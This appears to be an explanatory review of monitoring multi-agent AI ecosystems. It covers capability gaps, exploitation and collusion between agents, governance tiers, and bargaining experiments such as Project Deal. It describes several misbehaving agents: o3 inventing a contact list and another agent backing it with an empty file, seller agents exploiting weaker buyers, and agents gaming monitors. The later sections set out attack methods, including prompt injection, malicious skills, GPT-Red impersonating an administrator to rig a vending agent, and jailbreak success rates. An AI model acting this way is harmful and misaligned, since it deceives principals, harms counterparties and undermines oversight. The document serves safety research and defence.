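# Monitoring multi-agent AI ecosystems: capability gaps, exploitation between agents, and the choice of precautions

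## Multi-agent AI ecosystems and why they are monitored after release

A multi-agent AI ecosystem is a group of AI agents, run by one or more organisations, that affect one another through messages, markets, tools or shared data. Monitoring it means watching the agents while they do real work, to notice harm early enough to act, whether one agent is harming another or many together are harming someone outside the ecosystem. Many of the methods come from computer security and financial market supervision.

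In this setting, an agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) run in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes three steps in the loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, and observes the outcome, then starts again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent, because it has no loop.

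Suppose a company gives a procurement agent a budget of $20,000 to buy servers on an online marketplace, where several suppliers have their own agents that quote prices and close sales. The company is the buying agent's principal, the party that the agent acts for and that is responsible for it. Each supplier's agent is a counterparty to the buyer. Reid and colleagues use this case to show how a principal can lose control of a deal. The negotiation lasts several days, and partway through, the company realises it meant to authorise only $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. Its agent checked the limit only once, at the start, and agrees to a price above the new limit. The supplier did nothing wrong, and the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

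Agents can shape each other's behaviour without exchanging messages, as when two agents edit the same file or set prices after reading each other's prices.

Planned encounters between agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms and found that organisations run many agents but rarely connect them by design, and that most outward-facing agents follow narrow procedures. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but the suppliers are still people. Consumers adopt agents faster because no risk department has to approve their software. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, launched in Australia in January 2026. A firm that built its sales agent for human customers may therefore already be dealing with other people's agents without knowing it.

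### Capability gaps and exploitation

A capability gap is a measured difference between two agents in the ability that matters for their interaction. The relevant ability has to be specified because language models are uneven. They do best in programming, where a machine can check the output, and worse in law or long-range planning, where feedback comes late or never. A lead in programming is therefore a poor predictor of which agent will get the better deal when negotiating over servers. Better information can also give an agent an advantage, which can grow over repeated dealings. For example, a seller's agent that has dealt with the same buyer forty times has had many chances to learn the buyer's habits.

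A capability gap causes harm through exploitation, in which one agent gains at another's expense by using a weakness in it. The loss is the difference between what the weaker side got and what an evenly matched or uncompromised agent would have got in its place. If evenly matched agents would settle on $9,000 for the servers, but the seller's agent gets $9,600 because the buyer's agent raises its offer whenever it reads that another customer is waiting, the loss is $600. Reid and colleagues call this policy exploitation, and they expect it mostly where one agent is stronger, since the stronger agent is better able to spot the flaw. An attacker can also plant the weakness, for instance by prompt injection, which hides instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its principal.

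Exploitation in this sense requires no intent. A seller's agent told only to maximise margin may discover the tactic while it runs, and its principal may never learn of it.

The buyer could also pay the same $9,600 under honest competition. If servers are scarce and other customers really are waiting, an evenly matched agent would have paid as much, and nobody used a flaw in the buyer's agent. A seller's agent that makes only true claims but argues better than the buyer's agent is harder to classify. Under the definition above, it exploits the buyer only if its gain depends on a weakness in the buyer's agent. People will disagree about which cases qualify, since human markets tolerate a good deal of skilled bargaining.

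Error differs from exploitation in that no agent is following a strategy that profits from the loss. Two agents may interpret a "deadline" field differently, each act correctly on its own interpretation, and leave the buyer with servers that arrive a month late. If the supplier's agent then starts to choose ambiguous wording because late delivery is profitable, the error has become exploitation.

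In collusion, agents that ought to compete cooperate in a way that harms a third party. When suppliers' agents find that rivals match every price cut, they stop cutting, and all buyers pay more, even those with capable agents of their own. Something like this happened at German petrol stations after they adopted pricing algorithms, which did not use language models and had no explicit way to communicate with each other. Reid and colleagues cite a rise in margins of roughly 36% where two or three stations competed. Colluding firms have little reason to report collusion because they profit from it.

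An invoice for $9,600 looks the same whether the price resulted from scarcity, a flaw or a cartel. To tell these apart, an investigator needs a benchmark for the price that evenly matched agents would have agreed on, and some information about how the actual price was reached.

### What an operator can see and stop

Who can get that view depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

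Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If the company's procurement agent dealt only with the company's own finance and warehouse agents, the company could log every message, tool call and intermediate result. It could also stop any agent, withdraw its tools, or restore its work to a saved state. But the company would still struggle to interpret its records. Agents act faster than reviewers can follow, reviewers start approving actions by reflex, and the reasons for a single decision are scattered across the records of several agents. Sometimes no single step is decisive, because the harm resulted from many actions that were each reasonable.

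The marketplace is an example of federated governance, in which several organisations accept shared rules and use shared infrastructure. The buyer can see its own agent in full, but it can see only the messages and bids of the seller's agent, not its instructions or internal state. The buyer can halt its own agent but cannot take back a completed purchase, because the supplier may already have shipped the goods. The marketplace operator can do population-level monitoring, which means watching for patterns across many agents that no single agent's operator can see in its own records. It can also hold transactions for a time before they clear, suspend an agent, or trip a circuit breaker, a rule set in advance that slows or halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. The extent of these powers depends on what the members agreed to, including what data they share.

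In open environments, no party has the standing to govern the whole population of agents. Agents meet over public infrastructure with no platform between them, and an operator may be unable to learn who owns the agent on the other side, or whether it is an agent at all. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network with more than 1.5 million registered AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals. An operator can still see its own agent and the messages it receives. It can cap the agent's spending and rate of action, refuse counterparties, and treat every incoming message as untrusted, but it cannot stop anything outside its own systems.

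An organisation's tier depends on where it deploys its agent, regardless of how capable the agent is, and the organisation can move into a less governed tier without noticing. For example, a help desk built for human callers is no longer under singular governance once a customer uses an agent to contact it.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. In a small experiment on what such testing can miss, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling to the left, then put both on the same simulated road. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared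 with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each model followed the rules it had learned, so either could have passed a test of those rules on its own. The experiment shows that two agents that are competent separately can fail together, but its failure rate is not an estimate for real traffic, because the models are old and the experimenters built in the conflict.

A messier case comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name without pointing out that there was no list, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents searched for four days while humans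 repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. Testing o3 alone might catch this kind of invention, which is an ordinary fault of one model, but the four-day search depended on the other agents and the shared files.

Developers can test agents together, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The work grows quickly because the number of possible states increases combinatorially with the number of agents, and testers have to repeat their runs because the same starting point does not always lead to the same result. Testing across organisations is harder still because the counterparties are not available. The company buying servers can build stand-ins for the suppliers' agents, but its results are only as good as its guesses about how the suppliers configured the real ones. Even a joint test with the real agents cannot establish that an agent lacks a capability, because no finite number of tests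 can prove that, although one example is enough to prove that it has the capability. An agent that bargains fairly in a trial may also behave differently once real money changes the incentives.

Conditions also change after release. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that is tested against a handful of rivals and passes, but six months later competes with dozens for the same scarce slots, against strategies that have adapted. The tools available to agents change too. Reid and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute study of MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through a common protocol. It found that signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. AI authorship doesn't show whether a tool is safe, but an agent tested at the start of that period would have met rather different tools by the end.

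For some agents, testing before release may still be nearly enough. An agent that only sorts submitted documents into fixed fields, and cannot buy or sign anything, has so few possible actions that an assessor can check each one. The need for monitoring grows with the agent's freedom to act and the number of unfamiliar parties it interacts with.

Hammond and colleagues give the broadest account of what can go wrong. They sort failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, as on the simulated road; conflict, where agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without making the rest worse off; and collusion, where agents cooperate although they should not. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems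 of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has), and multi-agent security. Exploitation fits awkwardly into this scheme. An overcharge of $600 moves money from buyer to seller, and any other price would help one only by hurting the other, so by their definition it is not conflict. It falls under the risk factors instead, mainly information asymmetries, which include bargaining and deception, and multi-agent security, which includes vulnerable agents. A monitor built to catch breakdowns of cooperation would therefore miss exploitation in a market where every deal closes but the weaker side loses a little each time.

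### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring after release is a repeating cycle of six steps. Reid and colleagues describe controls for several of these steps but do not arrange them as one sequence. For the operator of the server marketplace, the cycle would go as follows.

1. Record who did what. The operator logs each agent's messages, bids and completed deals under a stable identity tied to a principal. Without that tie, a seller that misbehaves can return under a new name.
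2. Measure the capability gaps. The operator finds out how far apart the agents are in bargaining, for example by cross-play, which pairs each agent with every other and records both sides' results. It repeats the exercise when a participant changes its model.
3. Detect possible exploitation. One seller's agent might obtain higher prices for identical servers from buyers that use one particular model than from everybody else.
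4. Estimate the risk, which depends on how likely a harm is and how severe. A loss of $600 on one deal hardly matters. If 10,000 buying agents share the flaw because they share a model, and each makes one such purchase, the loss comes to $6 million. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.
5. Choose a measure. The operator might warn the affected buyers, require a person to approve purchases above a set sum, add a cooling-off period or suspend the seller's agent. All of these cost something in delay or lost trade.
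6. Check the effect. The operator looks at whether the price difference has gone, and it can plant known faults in the stream of transactions to find out whether its reviewers catch them.

Time to detection is the interval between the start of a harmful event and its discovery by someone able to act. The longer it is, the more damage can build up before any measure begins. Agents that trade at machine speed can do a great deal in an interval that a human supervisor would consider short.

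Agents and their principals can adapt to monitoring, and checking the effect also guards against this. Reid and colleagues advise marketplace operators to hide the trigger conditions of some circuit breakers so that agents do not game them. They also advise developers never to use a monitor's scores as a training signal, because an agent trained on them may learn to evade the monitor without changing its conduct.

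Much of this remains a research problem at the scale of a whole population. In its call for proposals, *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, the Cooperative AI Foundation says it would like to fund work including monitoring destabilising dynamics, preventing correlated failures and developing tools for overseeing networks of agents. In open environments the gap is institutional as well as technical. Reid and colleagues find that, by default, there is no vantage point for such monitoring and no operator to maintain one.

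## How a gap in capability becomes a loss for the weaker side

The $600 that the buyer lost on the servers is the weaker side's result against an equal minus its result against the stronger agent, for the same goods and on the same terms. Write R(w, x) for what a weak agent w obtains when it deals with agent x, and s for the stronger agent. Then

loss = R(w, w) − R(w, s).

Some researchers instead use two strong agents as the baseline and compute R(s, s) − R(w, s), which is what the weak agent's principal would gain by upgrading. This gain can differ a good deal from the loss. Suppose the weak buyer misreads volume discounts and overpays by $200 whoever is selling. An upgrade would save that $200, but the stronger seller did not cause the overpayment, and the loss excludes it because the buyer would make the same mistake with an equally weak seller. The gain from upgrading is therefore useful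 for choosing an agent, while an investigation of exploitation starts from the loss.

Either figure requires comparing two deals that differ only in one agent. Ordinary markets rarely provide such a pair because an owner sells a bicycle once, but experimenters can repeat the same sale with different agents.

### Project Deal

The best evidence on real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026), which describes a classified-ads market that the company ran for 69 employee volunteers in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each volunteer for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, and software chose at random which agent acted next. The agents agreed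 to deals without consulting the people they represented.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the runs differed. They learned only after completing a survey that one of the all-Opus runs was the real one, whose deals they would carry out in person. That run produced 186 deals totaling just over $4,000.

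The random assignment matters because people who choose a stronger model may also own better things or write more careful instructions. The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the difference Opus made compared with Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
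| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

An Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, so a Haiku buyer lost that much by facing Opus instead of another Haiku. A Haiku seller lost an estimated $2.45 when the buyer was Opus instead of Haiku. Either loss is about a fifth of the median price ($12) or an eighth of the mean ($20.05).

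This translation assumes that an Opus seller gains the same amount from every buyer, because Anthropic's regression has one term for the seller's model and one for the buyer's, but none for the combination. If Opus sellers in fact gained more from Haiku buyers than from Opus buyers, the $2.68 is an average of the two gains and understates what Haiku buyers lost.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This difference of $5.55 is more than twice the regression estimate of $2.45 for the same change of buyer, probably because the two averages cover different goods. Prices in this market ran from a few dollars to $65 and more, so a few different items can change an average substantially. Among twenty deals, replacing one $12 item with a $65 bicycle raises the average by $2.65, which is about as much as the estimated effect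 of a stronger seller.

The regression avoids this problem by comparing each item only with itself, using the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs. For example, the Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. The Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku. In a simpler check of the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more (p = 0.011).

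Some bias may remain, as Anthropic acknowledges, because only completed deals have a price and the agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 reflects search rather than bargaining. The difference hardly matters to the owner of the bicycle, but it matters to an investigator because finding a keener buyer takes nothing from anybody.

The price effects also leave out deals that never happened. Participants in the real run averaged about 5.4 deals each, counting purchases and sales, so a difference of two deals is large. An operator who compares only the prices of completed deals will miss this part of the disadvantage.

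Telling agents to bargain aggressively did not help, although other instructions might have made up for a weaker model. Sellers who gave this instruction got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in the interview. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Buyers who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not pay less.

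The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, the market was friendly, and both models came from the same developer. The direction of the effect is well supported for that setting, but its size, a fifth of the median price, can't be assumed to hold in procurement or housing.

### Satisfied users and unnoticed losses

The participants did not notice any of this. Anthropic asked them to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

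Participants also ranked their whole bundle of purchases and sales from each run. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku bundle. This is weaker evidence than the fairness ratings, because with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model's bundle for the result to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The result is compatible with a moderate preference for Opus.

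These people had more information than most customers do, because the survey showed them the results of all four runs. A customer in an ordinary market sees one price and judges it against their own expectation. Getting $38 for a broken bicycle seems reasonable to someone who never learns it could have sold for $65.

Monitoring therefore cannot rely on user satisfaction. Complaints and refund requests probably have the same weakness, since users file them when goods fail to arrive but seldom when a price is somewhat too high. Finding the loss requires comparing many deals for similar goods and knowing which agents made them, and a single user lacks the records to do either.

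When people sell something they wanted to get rid of, such as ping-pong balls, a loss nobody notices hardly seems a harm. Such a loss is harder to dismiss when one firm's agent makes the same small gain on every customer, because satisfied customers are unlikely to challenge the practice.

### Other bargaining experiments

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, all older than those in Project Deal, negotiate prices for electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. To measure how the capability gap affected prices, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones, then compared 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal. Against DeepSeek-R1, weak buyers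 paid 1 to 2% more than another DeepSeek-R1 agent did, and weak sellers received 7 to 14% less.

The baseline for these percentages is two strong agents, so they measure the value of an upgrade and not the loss as defined above. They are also percentages of the price, and a seller covers its costs out of the price, so its profit falls by a larger fraction. Across the wider experiment, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5, which closed many deals on thin margins. The average payment in the 39 negotiations was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive goods dominate the result, and the 2% may not hold for cheaper goods such as phones.

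In this experiment the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model shifted it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In Project Deal, the buyer's and seller's models had nearly equal effects. The set-up may explain some of the difference, since in Zhu and colleagues' negotiations the buyer always made the opening offer and only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

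In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) gave the agents a harder bargain, a supply contract that fixes both a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product will be high or low. Each round of delay multiplies a side's profit by that side's discount factor, which both agents know. A profit of $100 agreed in the third round is worth $81 at a factor of 0.9 and $16 at a factor of 0.4. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, conducted 9,840 of these negotiations.

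Each model also played against its own copy, so the study provides both terms of the loss. The table shows the percentage of the joint profit that the agent with the worse overall result obtained, first against its copy and then against the other model. Liang and Xu report the shares for most of these pairings, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| Agent that does worse / better | Buying: own copy → other model | Loss | Selling: own copy → other model | Loss | Average loss |
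|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini / GPT-5.2 | 41.9 → 35.2 | 6.7 | 58.1 → 47.7 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-Max / Gemini-3-Pro | 91.4 → 61.2 | 30.2 | 8.6 → 21.0 | −12.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.2 / Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 → 43.0 | −5.1 | 62.1 → 45.7 | 16.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-Max / GPT-5.2 | 91.4 → 59.1 | 32.3 | 8.6 → 33.6 | −25.0 | 3.7 |

Among OpenAI's models, the smaller GPT-5-mini loses to GPT-5.2 both when it buys and when it sells, as one would expect.

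The pattern does not hold between providers. All three models in the lower rows are their provider's flagship. Against a copy of itself, Qwen3-Max realises slightly more of the available joint profit than GPT-5.2 does (98.7% against 98.2%), yet it is the weakest seller of the three. An agent can be good at finding a contract with a large total profit but poor at claiming its share. The loss depends only on the share it claims, so ranking the models by general capability, or even by the efficiency of their contracts, would have missed the gap.

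The negative numbers point to a problem with the measure. Qwen3-Max does worse selling to a copy of itself than selling to Gemini, which implies that its users gain by meeting the stronger bargainer. This happens because the measure treats an identical copy as "an equal", and Qwen's copy is an unusually demanding buyer. Averaging over both roles removes the problem, because two copies that swap places must each end up with half. But some users, such as a procurement department, only buy. For a user with only one role, a fairer baseline would be the average result against a range of agents of similar strength, which cross-play can supply.

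Weak agents also lose money when they negotiate with equally weak ones. When models in the lowest of three capability tiers negotiated with copies of themselves, 19.2% of the negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, although the agents had instructions to reject such contracts. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and zero in the top tier. GPT-4o-mini, at 36.2%, accounted for much of the lowest tier's rate. Since these failures occur between equals, they are errors rather than exploitation, and a program that calculates the expected profit before signing would catch them.

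### What the stronger agent does differently

Liang and Xu attribute GPT-5.2's advantage over GPT-5-mini to waiting longer for a deal. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller model, the negotiation lasted 2.46 rounds on average, and when they swapped roles it lasted 2.03. GPT-5.2 made $931 as the seller, and GPT-5-mini made $680. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra delay reduces a deal's value by about 4%, a loss that a patient seller can easily accept.

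Holding out longer does not always work. Qwen3-Max averaged 3.75 rounds against its own copy, more than any of the other eight models, but was still the weakest seller against other providers' flagships. Gemini-3-Pro did best in those encounters, with extreme opening offers that claimed 82 to 92% of the joint profit. The ruby in Project Deal also fits this pattern, since the Opus agent's asking price was already $20 higher before any counteroffer.

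Some of the division of profit has nothing to do with the model. Liang and Xu set each side's patience by writing discount factors into the prompts. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67% of the joint profit when it was the patient side and about 26% when the seller was. In the trials where models played their own copies, patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the design could explain. But the design explained only 15% of the total, so most of the variation has no identified cause. "The same terms" in the definition of the loss has to include patience, because otherwise an agent whose principal told it to hurry will look exploited.

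Patience mattered so much because the discount factors were common knowledge and changed what each side stood to lose by delay. Aggressive instructions had no effect in Project Deal, perhaps because a request to "negotiate hard" changes little more than the tone.

Inside information is another possible source of advantage. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 15 risks, including one in which an agent that knows its counterparty's constraints sets its offers to extract as much as it can. That scenario belongs to a group that also covers price collusion among sellers and the capture of scarce, cheap computing time. Across the group, Huang and colleagues found that warnings and appeals to fairness were often not enough when the environment did not enforce them.

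Zhu and colleagues observed how such knowledge can leak. They gave some buyers a budget 20% above the retail price and told them not to reveal it unless necessary. Many revealed it anyway when the seller asked. The seller then quoted prices close to the budget, and sometimes the buyer accepted a price above retail without objecting. The seller was exploiting a flaw in the buyer's agent, and the stronger models in the experiment did not overpay in this way.

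*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides fairly strong contrary evidence. In its experiments, pairs of identical agents negotiated the purchase of a car with ten terms, from price and delivery date to colour and warranty. In some trials the seller received a ranked list of what the buyer cared about, but the list did not help the seller. On a scale where 0 is the point of walking away and 1 is the ideal outcome, informed sellers scored 0.044 lower than uninformed sellers, while their buyers scored 0.069 higher. Given the standard errors, the seller's drop is small enough to be chance, but the buyer's gain probably is not.

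The agents had understood the list, since their written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. Sellers then moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. When Cosentino and colleagues made the agents name a concession and a matching demand before each offer, the contracts got no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price.

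These results are consistent with those on leaked budgets. A budget is a single number, which a seller can use immediately by quoting a price just below it. A list of preferences helps only an agent that can trade one term against another over several turns, which these models did not manage.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make use of a strong bargaining position. In its scenario, a house seller will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer can pay no more than $235,000. People given this task typically settled at $230,000. The paper also varied each side's time pressure and the quality of its alternative if the talks failed, but the models' behavior mostly did not change. With details of the local market in its prompt, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 both when the seller's position was weak and when the buyer's was strong, although the buyer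 should have been able to push the price down in both cases.

Shah and colleagues tested four small OpenAI models, each playing only against itself, and concluded that better models do not negotiate better. Because each model faced an equal opponent, this result has little bearing on what happens when a strong agent meets a weak one. Cosentino and colleagues' agents were also evenly matched. Both papers do show that an agent can have an advantage in information or position and fail to benefit from it.

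This makes the price differences in Project Deal easier to understand. An agent can ask $60 for a ruby where another would have asked $40 without having any theory of its counterparty. On the present evidence, much of the stronger side's gain comes from opening higher and conceding less, and relatively little from outwitting the other side. A monitor that searches the messages for manipulation would find nothing wrong in most of these deals. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in all of these experiments. An agent that could turn a list of preferences into a sequence of trades would also have a further advantage, which none of these experiments measured.

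### Unequal access to strong agents

If stronger agents get better terms, it matters who has them. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways people's access can differ. Agents may be unavailable to some people because of price, language or missing infrastructure. They may differ in quality, which includes reliability and access to tools as well as the underlying model. And some users can run many agents while others can afford only one. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but its account of the market is plausible. Providers generally charge more for the text that more capable models process, and long tasks involve a lot of text, so providers tend to offer cheap basic agents to everyone and keep the best planning and the widest set of tools for those who pay.

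Zhu and colleagues describe a pairing that this could make common, in which a consumer uses a small model that runs on a phone and the merchant uses a large model in a data centre. If a household spent $30,000 a year through an agent using the small model and overpaid by 2% on every purchase, it would lose $600 a year, and no single receipt would look unusual. The household's agent could not easily detect the overpayment either, for the same reason that Project Deal's participants could not.

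The number of agents on each side also matters. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which several limited agents outperform one better agent, especially when they use different models and tools. A company that sends fifty modest agents to collect quotes may get better terms than a rival with one excellent agent. In that case, comparing one agent from each company would wrongly suggest that the rival had the advantage.

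Sharp and colleagues also see ways in which agents could reduce inequality. Widely available agents could compare prices, point out deceptive offers and bargain for people who would never have done so themselves. It is still unclear whether someone with a weak agent is worse off than someone with none. Neither *Project Deal* nor Zhu and colleagues' consumer-market experiment had a group that bargained for itself, so they show only that a weak agent gets less than a strong one.

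*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that early evidence points to predictable losses for the less well-equipped side, but leaves open whether this is worse than the inequality people already live with. It also argues that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users. It mentions two remedies that others have proposed: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar capability.

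Matching agents by capability would require the right measure of capability. A credential based on general capability would probably have put Qwen3-Max and Gemini-3-Pro in the same class, because both are flagships of the same generation. Yet averaged over both roles, Qwen3-Max lost slightly more to Gemini-3-Pro than GPT-5-mini lost to the larger model in its own family.

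## How agents attack other agents, and how far capability protects them

In Project Deal, the stronger agents gained by asking for more and conceding less. A supplier that wants more than its agent can get by hard bargaining could have the agent attack the buyer's agent with false claims, hidden commands or a tampered tool. Capability protects an agent less against these attacks than in bargaining, because a weak agent with a good attack can defeat a strong one.

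### Three routes into an agent

Persuasion happens in the conversation. For example, a seller's agent claims that another customer is waiting, or that the buyer's own engineers have approved this server, and the buyer's agent changes its decision. A filter cannot simply block such messages, because negotiation consists of attempts to influence the other side.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text an agent may read, such as a product description, a review or a web page. Developers train models to rank text by its source, with the principal's instructions above anything a tool or web page returns. Prompt injection succeeds when the model gets this ranking wrong.

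An attacker can also target agents indirectly, by corrupting a tool or the registry from which many agents download tools. Fortune (2026) reported that 14 fake "skills", or add-on tools, appeared within days on ClawHub, a registry for the agent software OpenClaw. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected the computers they ran on, and one reached the registry's front page. A stronger model helps less against this attack, because a skill is ordinary code with access to files and the internet, and the model does not control the code once it is running.

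The routes can also combine. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) points out that an attacker who controls an agent's decisions can misuse its tools even if the tools' code has no flaw.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack by OpenAI on a small business, a vending machine run by an agent in the company's office. OpenAI had trained the attacking agent, also called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in its own models. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator and got the vending agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Selling the new item at that price would lose at least $99.50, whereas facing a stronger bargainer in Project Deal cost roughly $2.50 per item.

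### What the capability gap predicts

To find out how much an attacker gains from being more capable than its target, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of models. In each pair, the attacker tried to talk the target into answering harmful requests that it should refuse, which is known as jailbreaking. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and defined the gap as

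gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For an attacker that scores 0.60, the logit is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. For a target that scores 0.80, it is ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39. The gap is about −0.98, and the minus sign means the attacker is the weaker model. Logits give more weight to gains near the top of the scale, where mistakes are already rare. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 counts as much as a rise from 0.40 to 0.60, because each multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.25.

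Panfilov and colleagues converted the success rates into logits as well and fitted a straight line for each target. The median line is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

Converted back into percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve. The table gives its predictions for four pairs.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | −1.79 | 2% |
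| 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.98 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.98 | 71% |

These are high estimates of the danger. A request counted as answered if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the fit used whichever of four attack methods worked best on each pair. Panfilov and colleagues also removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers would not refuse to take part.

Four early Meta models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, resisted much stronger attackers than their exam scores would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training explains this. Llama 2 was known for refusing even harmless requests, and Meta seems to have trained the small Llama 3 on attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. The median line leaves out these four models, so it describes models with ordinary safety training and understates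 how much heavy safety training can protect a model.

The study covers models that are now old. The attackers came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and the best of them scored about 0.62. The 29 targets also included Gemini models, GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o-series and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These commercial targets all scored higher than every attacker, so no frontier model faced an equal or stronger opponent. The study also measured only jailbreaking, which most resembles the persuasion route, so the curve may not hold for instructions planted in a product description.

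### Newer models and planted instructions

A Google DeepMind team later ran a similar comparison for prompt injection with models from 2026, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The team built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker can write into one tool result. The attack succeeds if the agent then takes a specified unrelated action, such as logging somebody's blood pressure. The team made most of these actions harmless so that a model could not pass just by recognising danger. Sixteen copies of the attacking model shared notes and had up to 320 attempts in total.

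The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios ended in a successful attack. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the weakest of the four Gemini attackers and Gemini 4 Argon the strongest.

| Defender | 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 66 | 90 |
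| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94 | 99 | 99 |

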